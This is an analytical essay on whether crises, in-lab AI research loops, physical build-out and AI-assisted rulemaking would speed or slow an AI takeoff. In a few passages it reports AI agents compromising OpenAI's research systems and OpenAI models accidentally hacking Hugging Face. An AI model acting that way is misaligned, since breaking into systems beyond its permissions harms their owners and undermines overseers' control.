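Alesina and Drazen think the model applies to any policy with big winners and losers, which would include many of the rules that AI might require. But in this model, a crisis speeds up change only by hurting the people who are holding out. If a shortage of doctors made patients wait months for a prescription, the patients would suffer most of the harm. A medical association that opposed prescribing by AI could keep opposing it with little harm to itself, unless angry voters punished it for doing so.

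### Powers that outlast the emergency

A crisis might also have a lasting effect because governments keep powers they take during it. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs found that the US federal government grew suddenly in the two world wars and the Great Depression, then shrank afterwards but stayed larger than it would otherwise have been. New agencies and legal precedents survived, and people had got used to the government doing more. For example, employers began withholding income tax from most workers' pay in 1943 to help finance the war, and they still do.

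Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, tested the idea on federal spending since 1800. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Depression clearly fitted the pattern of permanently higher spending after a crisis. Without these adjustments, the Civil War and the Second World War also appeared to fit. This is a partial test, because Higgs was more interested in what the government had the authority to do than in how much it spent. For example, conscripting soldiers costs less than hiring them but is a much greater use of government power.

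Permissions granted in an emergency can outlast it, just as emergency controls can. In March 2020 Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, began paying for video appointments with patients at home almost anywhere in the country. Congress extended most of these rules several times after the Covid emergency ended in 2023. A government that let hospitals use AI more freely for a year because of a crisis might find that permission hard to withdraw, though a temporary ban might be just as hard to lift.

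### What happened after past crises

In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010) studied two reforms that tend to have determined opponents, opening up trade and loosening labour laws, in about 100 countries from 1960 to 2000. They found that political crises mattered more than economic ones. As Campos and Nugent explain in *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* (2011), economic crises usually had little effect or held reform back. Political crises often helped trade reform but frequently hindered the loosening of labour laws. Campos and Nugent suggest that political crises can break up the coalitions that block reform. Defeat in war and occupation are extreme examples of this.

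Two later studies used the same catalogue of financial crises, which covers 70 countries. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) counted 306 crises and measured reform in areas such as trade, banking, farming and electricity between 1973 and 2006. In democracies, crises had no significant effect on reform. After crises, autocracies undid earlier market reforms in several sectors, perhaps because rulers who feared losing power wanted to please established businesses.

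*Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) compares both politics and policy in the five years before a crisis with the five years after it. The governing parties' share of the vote, which averaged 56 per cent, was about 6 percentage points lower after a banking crisis, whether or not the government in power during the crisis had survived it. Parliaments also split into more parties, and in surveys more people placed themselves at the political extremes. A government is therefore likely to have a weaker majority for passing a difficult reform when that reform would be most useful.

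The evidence that this weakness blocks reform is less clear, as Mian and colleagues acknowledge. Financial rules often changed after crises, but not by much. On a 21-point scale of financial liberalisation, the average change ranged from a fall of 0.13 points after banking crises to a rise of 0.78 after currency crises. The scale's designers don't count a change of less than 1 point as a reform.

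Very severe crises may be different. Campos and Nugent describe a study of more than 150 countries by Allan Drazen and William Easterly, who found that extremely high inflation led to more reform, but large deficits and shrinking economies did not. In *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi found that governments were more likely to bring large deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, especially if they were new, had a large majority or faced few checks on their power. These results fit the war of attrition fairly well. Gokmen and colleagues counted inflation of as little as 20 per cent a year as a crisis, and many groups can live with that for a long time.

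These studies are an imperfect guide to AI because they mostly count a move towards freer markets as reform. A government that responded to a bank collapse with strict new controls could therefore appear to have reversed reform. An economic takeoff might need new safeguards as well as new permissions. Mian and colleagues also counted large changes in either direction, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether crises made such changes more common.

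### Emergencies with a plan ready

Some crises have produced very fast decisions, often because somebody had already worked out what to do. Alesina and Drazen point out that successful plans to end inflation often resembled earlier plans that had failed or been rejected. Raymond Poincaré stabilised the French currency in 1926 with a programme much like his unsuccessful one of 1924. The delay came from the argument over who would pay, and once that ended, the government did not need to design anything new.

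The Covid vaccines also owed a lot to preparation. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 11 months later. Researchers had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades. The FDA's power to authorise a medical product in an emergency came largely from a 2004 law that Congress passed with bioterrorism in mind. Governments also promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could start manufacturing during the trials.

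Even so, the FDA's advisers did not meet until 10 December, a delay that MacAskill and Moorhouse link to official schedules. Part of the delay was scientific, because the FDA had asked for about two months of safety data on a typical volunteer. The companies applied on 20 November, soon after they had those data, which left 20 days for official review and scheduling. That was about 6 per cent of the 11 months, but it would have been almost two-fifths of the total if everything else had gone ten times faster. British regulators, who had been reviewing the data as they came in, approved the vaccine eight days before the American meeting.

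AI itself caused an emergency of this kind in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had already told the American government. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026), the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Both companies moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

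They could do this because the replacement already existed. The American standards agency, NIST, had published new encryption standards in 2024, after a public competition that began in 2016. NIST wanted protection against future quantum computers, but the new standards also avoid the weaknesses that the AI models found. Without that work, network operators would have had little to switch to when the warning came. There was also no war of attrition, because few companies had any reason to defend the old encryption. The new deadlines are still only promises, and a hospital with old equipment may find the change much harder than an AI company.

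International talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, have gone far more slowly. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can delay them. The war in Ukraine showed how important drones had become, but that also gave military powers a reason to avoid committing to limits.

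Talks on banning nuclear tests moved faster after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban since 1958, and in August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a partial one that left out underground tests. The crisis came two months later, and the three governments signed a partial ban in August 1963. The crisis had probably made them keener to reach an agreement, but they also had a draft to start from and needed only three countries to agree.

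Most existing plans for an AI emergency concern safety. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and that a few governments had begun to require some of these practices. There are also proposals to pace AI development. After a serious accident, a government could turn such documents into law within months. Reorganising hospitals around AI would require settling much more, including who pays for mistakes and what happens to the staff.

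### When the technology causes the crisis

People who expect crises to speed up a takeoff are usually thinking of problems that AI could solve. If AI caused the crisis, voters might want less AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. Others used the breaches to argue for more AI in cyber defence.

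The oil crisis of 1973–74 greatly sped up France's adoption of nuclear power, though the change still took more than 15 years. After oil prices roughly quadrupled, the French government decided to build nuclear power stations as fast as it could. The state electricity company had already ordered several reactors of the chosen design. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than 10 per cent in 1973 to about 75 per cent in 1990.

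In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but American regulators issued no new operating licences for almost a year. They also introduced stricter rules for things like training and evacuation plans. On Long Island, local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan for a new reactor at Shoreham, which had cost more than 5 billion dollars. The Shoreham reactor never entered commercial service. American utilities did not order another reactor for almost 30 years.

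Reactor orders were already falling before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which probably made the decline longer and deeper. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and reactors were becoming more expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus estimated in 2016 that, among American reactors finished before the accident, those begun in 1972 cost more than twice as much to build, after inflation, as those begun in 1967. Costs rose further for reactors that were still under construction in 1979.

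Not all the reforms after the accident held the industry back. Within nine months, the utilities had set up a body to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from mistakes. By the early 2000s, American reactors were producing around 90 per cent of their maximum output, up from less than 60 per cent around the time of the accident. Stricter oversight may have helped by preventing breakdowns. An AI accident could lead to standards that eventually make hospitals and banks more willing to use AI, but adoption would be slower in the meantime.

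Restriction can also be much faster than adoption. Four days after the Fukushima nuclear disaster began in Japan on 11 March 2011, the German government announced that it would temporarily shut down its oldest reactors. That summer, parliament voted to close all of the country's reactors by 2022. This plan was also ready to use, because Germany had adopted a phase-out in 2002 and relaxed it only months before the disaster. A government can close a power station with one order, whereas France had to train engineers, find sites and build dozens of reactors.

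### How to tell whether an AI crisis speeds up reform

Researchers could learn a lot from the first major AI crisis by recording which rules governments changed, whether each change allowed more or less use of AI, and when it began to affect what people did. Counting new laws would not be enough, because the count would not distinguish emergency bans from emergency permissions.

Comparing places that faced the same crisis with different preparations would be particularly useful. Suppose a cyberattack caused by AI disrupted hospitals in two American states, and only one had already drafted rules for using AI safely in hospitals. If that state allowed wider use within a year while the other banned it, preparation would seem to matter more than the crisis. If both banned it and kept the bans for years, crises caused by AI would seem more likely to slow an economic takeoff. Researchers should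 also compare such cases with a pandemic or a war in which AI was part of the solution.

Researchers would need to measure in months how quickly institutions change after a crisis, because a reform made within the five years that Mian and colleagues studied could still come too late for a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*.

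## Whether a takeoff inside a few firms needs wider institutional change

Premise 1 of the slow-takeoff argument is that a takeoff requires institutional change. The main objection is that the decisive research could happen inside a few AI companies. These companies depend on the outside world for chips, electricity and money, but relying on existing institutions doesn't require changing them. A company that orders chips, for example, relies on contract law, which already exists. Slow reform would hold the company back only if it needed a new rule or the repeal of an existing one.

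### The research loop and its supplies

AI research runs in a cycle. Researchers think of a change that might make a model better or cheaper to train, write the code and test it in experiments. They then combine the successful changes in a large training run, and the new model helps with the next round. Most of the computing power goes on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

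The company can do all of this on its own premises, but its supplies come from outside.

| What the laboratory needs | Existing institutions it relies on | When it might need new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, code and experiments | Employment contracts and the company's own rules | If a government required outside approval for research |
| Chips | Contracts with manufacturers, export licences | If a government banned sales to the company or its country |
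| Electricity and buildings | Building permits, grid connections | If demand outgrew what the present procedures can approve |
| Capital | Stock markets, company law | Rarely |
| Revenue | Contracts, customers' own rules | If the biggest remaining markets were ones where the law keeps AI out |

Existing institutions can still be slow. *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024) reported that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. An AI company that needs the electricity has to wait that long even though nobody has to pass a law. But a five-year procedure is much less of an obstacle than an institution that takes generations to change.

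A company can change its own rules within days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes two examples. On 20 July, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it required staff to run Astra only in more secure environments.

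In the following week, Astra-class models received 59 per cent less computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Researchers gave other models more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so the new rule redirected the research more than it reduced it.

### How much of the research AI does

By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Running time is a poor measure of progress, because hours spent on a failed task count as much as hours spent on a successful one. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

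OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which followed in November, reports that in October agents working without help completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher was using 2,400 dollars' worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in August.

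The 46 per cent success rate covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so it does not measure how much of the research AI does. Researchers probably keep the tasks they expect agents to fail. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in the September data.

Planning is hard to automate partly because nobody can quickly check whether a plan was good. Kapoor and colleagues tested this side of research with the agents' papers that expert reviewers rejected. They describe these as first results and intend to repeat the test with newer models. A laboratory can make progress without papers that would satisfy a reviewer, since even a dull change is useful if it cuts training costs by 5 per cent. But somebody has to decide which changes to try, and the rejected papers suggest that agents were not yet good at this.

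The best outside evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and their risks. It spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

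Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A separate calculation gives the conclusions some support. Anthropic had reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted that coding is only part of research but estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could do. The estimate assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

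If METR is roughly right, an AI company has doubled its speed of progress without waiting for a new law or a change in customs outside the company. That is direct evidence against premise 1, at least for the early part of a capability takeoff.

### When the loop could keep itself going

AI progress could double in speed and then accelerate no further. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without extra researchers or chips. To estimate how close companies are to this point, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7.

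Their condition is

*r* × *q* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a company can train an equally good model with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. *q* is the proportional increase in research effort from making AI one point better. *k* is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold, which the data suggest is about 6.5. The condition therefore becomes *q* > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

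The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had improved by about 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. On these figures, AI supplied a little over half of the growth in research effort needed to keep up the pace, and the rest had to come from extra people and chips.

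This is a very rough estimate. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true average may have been below 9 per cent. But it is an average over more than a year, and recent improvements have probably helped more than early ones. The calculation also dates from September, before METR published its assessment.

A company below the threshold needs a growing supply of chips and researchers from outside to maintain its rate of progress, while one above it could in principle keep accelerating for a while with the data centres it already has.

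Even then, the acceleration might soon stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes costing $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process free, training would still cost $50 million, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

They expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one. A computer can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it might take months to find out whether a hospital has organised its wards better. However, a narrow system might discover a method that lets AI learn a new job from only a few examples, which could quickly make AI useful almost everywhere.

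### Better methods, chips and data

How far a laboratory could get with its existing chips depends on where progress comes from. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had generally assumed. According to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

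But Jared Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. The two views are compatible because researchers use a lot of computing power to find better algorithms.

Some algorithms also help only when a training run is large enough. In an extreme version of this idea, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is the computing power used in training, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company can do bigger training runs. A company in this position might have brilliant algorithms but still have to wait for a power station.

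In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that such algorithms make a takeoff based on software alone less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so growth in computing power would not greatly exaggerate the measured gains. Only the companies have the data to settle this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

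Data are another possible limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, while better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what leading companies use, so the balance may differ for the best models.

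If data matter this much, progress in each field would also depend on how easily a company can get the right kind. A company can generate mathematics and programming problems and check the answers by computer. But to train AI for medicine, it might need patients' records, which privacy laws protect, or help from thousands of doctors. This is another reason why a takeoff inside a company would probably be narrow at first.

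### Who pays for the chips

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research would not lead an AI takeoff. They cited official estimates that private research and development had added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth since the late 1980s, and argued that automating ordinary work would be worth far more. They also thought research jobs required so many skills that AI able to do them fully could already do many easier jobs. In their view, progress needs ever more computing power, which AI companies will have to fund by selling AI across the economy. They helped to found a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs, so they have a stake in this view.

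Their figure for productivity covers research of every kind, most of which does nothing to speed up further research. Automated AI research might be different because it could produce better researchers. The evidence from Anthropic also suggests that research can speed up before AI has had much effect on the wider economy. On the other hand, AI can already do some parts of a researcher's job well, but a laboratory needs all of them. The large gap between agents' success at checking training runs and at writing complex code supports this point about skills.

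The argument about money becomes stronger the longer a takeoff lasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a company spends $50 billion on computing this year and triples its spending every year. Six years from now, it would spend about $36 trillion, more than the United States currently produces in a year. Cheaper chips would postpone the problem, but the company couldn't go on like this for long unless the economy also grew very fast. That growth would require AI to spread into hospitals, banks and government offices, where institutions could slow its adoption.

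Investors can fund the first few years. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment has largely financed AI companies' spending, and that their budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. But investors expect customers to pay in the end, so slow adoption outside the company will eventually slow the research inside it unless the loop becomes self-sustaining while investors are still willing to pay. In that case, slow adoption may do little to limit a capability takeoff.

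### Models that never leave the company

A company can also use its best model for research without selling it. The data Kaplan published include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

A company might keep such a model in-house because it could not make the model safe enough to sell. OpenAI wrote in September that it would slow or stop the deployment of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. But a model kept in-house can still be dangerous. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research systems.

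In the short run, a company that keeps its best model internal weakens the case that institutions would slow a capability takeoff. It can use the model to improve its research and to build weaker models that it is willing to sell, without needing hospitals to trust the best model or offices to reorganise around it.

The effect on revenue depends on what competitors do. If one company holds back its best model and another releases a better one than the first company sells, customers can switch, and the first company will have less money for chips. If all the leading companies hold back their best models, none loses customers to the others, but people have less reason to spend more on AI. Revenue might then grow too slowly to pay for the next generation of data centres. Investors might fill the gap for a time, though they would have to value a product that nobody outside the company could test.

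An internal-only policy might also create a need for a new institution. If a company can't sell a model until outsiders believe it is safe, they need an examiner they trust to report honestly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to the company's internal systems. They would check safety practices and monitor, among other things, how much of the research AI does and how the company divides its computing power. METR's experience with redactions shows how much the value of these evaluations would depend on what the evaluators could publish.

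### Robots, factories and permits

An economic takeoff would require growth in physical production as well as better software, because much of what people buy is physical. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a system could double in size about once a year using today's physical technology. In the third stage, much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

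The effect of permits on this process depends on how often the builders need one. Growing from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or about ten years at one doubling a year. If a government took three years to approve the whole programme in advance, growth would start later but continue at the same rate, and the expansion would take 13 years. But if each new generation of factories had to wait an extra year for its own permits, the permits would limit the growth rate itself. Every doubling would take two years, and the expansion would take 20.

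Builders can sometimes avoid a slow permit by choosing where to build. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a working data centre in 122 days. It powered the site partly with gas turbines, which it ran for about a year before the county issued an air-pollution permit for 15 of them. For a second Memphis site, it put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators treated them as temporary equipment that did not yet need a permit. Residents and environmental groups objected in both places, but the company had electricity by then.

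A single permissive country could in theory start an economic takeoff. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of world output, roughly Saudi Arabia's share, doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent. World output would more than double between the third year and the seventh, which meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. After seven years, the country would be producing more than the whole world had at the start.

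A country with permissive rules would still depend heavily on its trading partners. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The United Arab Emirates has land, energy and a government that wants data centres, and in May 2025 it announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. But its own AI company, G42, needed a licence from the United States for a large purchase of chips and had to wait until November to get it.

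Some of the time it takes to build a chip factory has little to do with permission. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) compared how long factories built between 1990 and 2020 took from the start of construction to production. The average was 736 days in the United States and 584 in Japan, the fastest country. Building in Japan instead of the United States would therefore have saved about a fifth of the time, and most of the rest was presumably spent on construction and installing machines. AI-directed robots might do that work faster, but changing the rules on where a company may build would not speed it up.

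A country that doubled its output every year would also alarm other countries. They might copy its rules, as the argument about competition predicts, or they might stop selling it chips and minerals. To grow larger than the rest of the world combined, the country would probably need other governments either to cooperate or to be too weak to stop it.

### A different answer for each kind of takeoff

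For a capability takeoff, premise 1 looks mostly false. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace using existing institutions, and nobody has identified a new one it would need to double its pace again. The most likely exception is a loop that stays below the self-sustaining threshold for many years. The leading companies would then need so many chips and so much electricity that they would depend on faster growth in the whole economy, or on much quicker approval of power plants and data centres.

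Premise 1 is much more plausible for an economic takeoff, but the changes required are narrower than those assumed in the argument that a takeoff would last generations. Permits, export licences and limits on what AI may do at work are formal rules, which governments have often changed within a few years. A takeoff could also begin in one place or industry while most others kept their old rules. The takeoff would still need some governments to allow very rapid construction near people's homes, and others to keep selling that place what it could not make itself.

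## AI that drafts, administers and enforces rules

An economic takeoff would require governments to rewrite many formal rules, and AI could do some of that work. If AI could do most of it, premise 3 of the slow-takeoff argument would fail even without a crisis. Software can already draft a regulation in minutes, but there are several other stages before and after drafting, and some of them are spent mostly waiting for people.

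American federal regulations make a good test case because auditors have timed some of them. Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency such as the FDA. The agency decides it needs a rule, drafts one and estimates its costs and benefits. It then publishes a proposal, considers the public's comments and publishes a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. Officials then have to apply the rule to individual cases and catch people who break it.

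### Proposals, drafts and impact analysis

Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that the early work on a rule has no typical length and is sometimes a large part of the process. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) mentions a light-truck fuel economy rule that drew on decades of earlier work. AI could help officials notice problems sooner. In 2016, for example, the FDA began experimenting with software that searched reports of side effects for links to particular drugs.

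But agencies may not be short of ideas for rules. Elizabeth Skerry (2026) argues in *Don't Believe the Hype* that their biggest problem is corporate and political opposition to finishing rules, which a faster search for new subjects would not reduce. She wrote this for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any government use of AI in rulemaking.

AI could save the most time in drafting. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, its chief lawyer, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first version. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One attendee recalled that the sample document seemed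 to lack the text of the regulation itself.

All of these figures are targets or sales talk. DOT had reportedly used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it. It is hard to find out what has happened since. In an abstract featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that American agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it for specific ones. Without that information, nobody outside government can compare AI-assisted rules with the rest.

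AI could also speed up the impact analysis, for instance by estimating the costs of fifty versions of a rule instead of three, but someone would have to check the estimates. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) suggests that agencies should not use a language model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing it. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a claim that it fits every relevant decision. Ascher therefore wants agencies to produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review. Skerry expects that checking an AI-written record would often take longer than compiling it by hand. Neither measured this, and Ascher warns that judgements about what language models can do go out of date quickly.

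The most ambitious American plan was to use an AI tool to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The Washington Post described the plan in July 2025, based on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. According to the presentation, the tool had made decisions on more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, though a housing official told the newspaper that it had misread some of the law. By November 2025 DOGE no longer existed as a separate body.

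Choosing a rule to delete is much quicker than deleting it. An agency must go through the same steps to rescind a rule as to make one, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Other agencies have continued similar projects, and the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Democracy Forward, a legal campaign group, has sued four agencies for records of how they use AI to dismantle regulations.

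### Consultation

An agency has to respond to every significant comment on a proposed rule, and a controversial proposal can attract many thousands. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. Several agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, now use or are testing AI for this work, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

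The best measurements come from Britain, where a government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. This took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the tool because it had two chances to find a match, while each group had only one.

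The F1 score is a fairer measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool gives a response a theme that the reviewers did not, or misses one that they did. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. On this task, the tool was about as reliable as the experts and far faster.

The government also hopes to save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. This forecast is probably too high. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, £20 million is roughly what the government spends on analysing all of its 500 or so consultations a year. Some of that work would remain, since experts would still have to check the results. In the water review, experts also read the responses from important organisations in full.

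AI does not shorten the time that the public needs to read a proposed rule and comment on it. An American presidential order says that people should usually have at least 60 days to comment. Agencies can sometimes skip this stage, for example in an emergency. GAO found that they published no proposal for about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010. A government may therefore save more time by using an exemption than by using AI, though it then learns less about what might go wrong.

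AI also makes public comments easier to write. Southern California's air quality authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing it, according to Skerry. The comments may not have decided the vote, but a regulator that receives them has to find out how many represent real people, which takes extra time.

### White House and court review

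The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews a significant rule before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version, generally for up to 90 days each time. OIRA reviewed 12 of the 16 rules in GAO's study, and ten of them changed, five in the wording of the regulation. AI might find a conflict between two agencies' rules in minutes, but the agencies would still have to agree on which one should change its rule. After OIRA's review, a rule can wait weeks or months for publication, according to The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay*.

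Much of the remaining delay comes from decisions about what to work on. Officials told GAO that rules with a deadline from Congress or a court may move faster, while others wait as staff handle more urgent work. An agency could save some of this time without AI by giving a rule top priority.

If opponents sue an agency, judges ask whether it reasonably connected the evidence to its decision. Lauren McFerran, who runs a trade union institute on technology, told Government Executive that an agency could find this hard to show if nobody knew how an AI system had reached its conclusions. She expects heavy use of AI in deregulation to bring more scrutiny from judges, and thinks it may not lead to more repeals.

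Courts can also be slow to change their own procedures. US federal judiciary officials have tried to write rules for the use of AI in litigation, but lawyers and judges objected, and the officials could not settle on a definition of AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the officials are close to shelving the project.

### How much time a faster draft would save

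The 16 rules that GAO studied took just over four years on average, from about eight months for a rule on online forums for shareholders to nearly 14 years for one on the drug labels that doctors read. The four from the Department of Transportation took an average of 18 months from the start of work to the published proposal, and another 21.5 months to the final rule.

If DOT meets its 30-day target and OIRA's review takes three months, DOT could publish a proposal after four months instead of 18. The table shows how this would change the total, and how the total would change if DOT also finished its work on the final rule in one month, between a two-month consultation and OIRA's second review.

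| | Months to proposal | Months from proposal to final rule | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four DOT rules | 18 | 21.5 | 39.5 | – |
| First draft in 30 days | 4 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| Final rule also written in 30 days | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| All writing and analysis instant | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4.9 |

Cutting only the drafting time to 30 days makes the process about 1.5 times faster, because more than half of the time came after the proposal. For all 16 rules together, the same calculation gives about 2.2 times faster. The last row shows the limit the bottleneck formula would predict, since consultation and review still take eight months however good the AI is. But a president could shorten most of those eight months by issuing a new order. With two-week reviews and a one-month consultation, instant drafting would reduce the total to two months.

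If a court overturned a badly reasoned rule, the agency could lose all the time it had saved. Suppose a lawsuit takes 18 months and an agency that loses has to start again. If DOT had made the rule in 25.5 months, each defeat would add another 43.5 months. Drafting in 30 days saves 14 months, so it would shorten the average total time only if it raised the share of rules that courts overturn by less than about 32 percentage points. An increase below that threshold could still do harm, because businesses would not know which rules would last.

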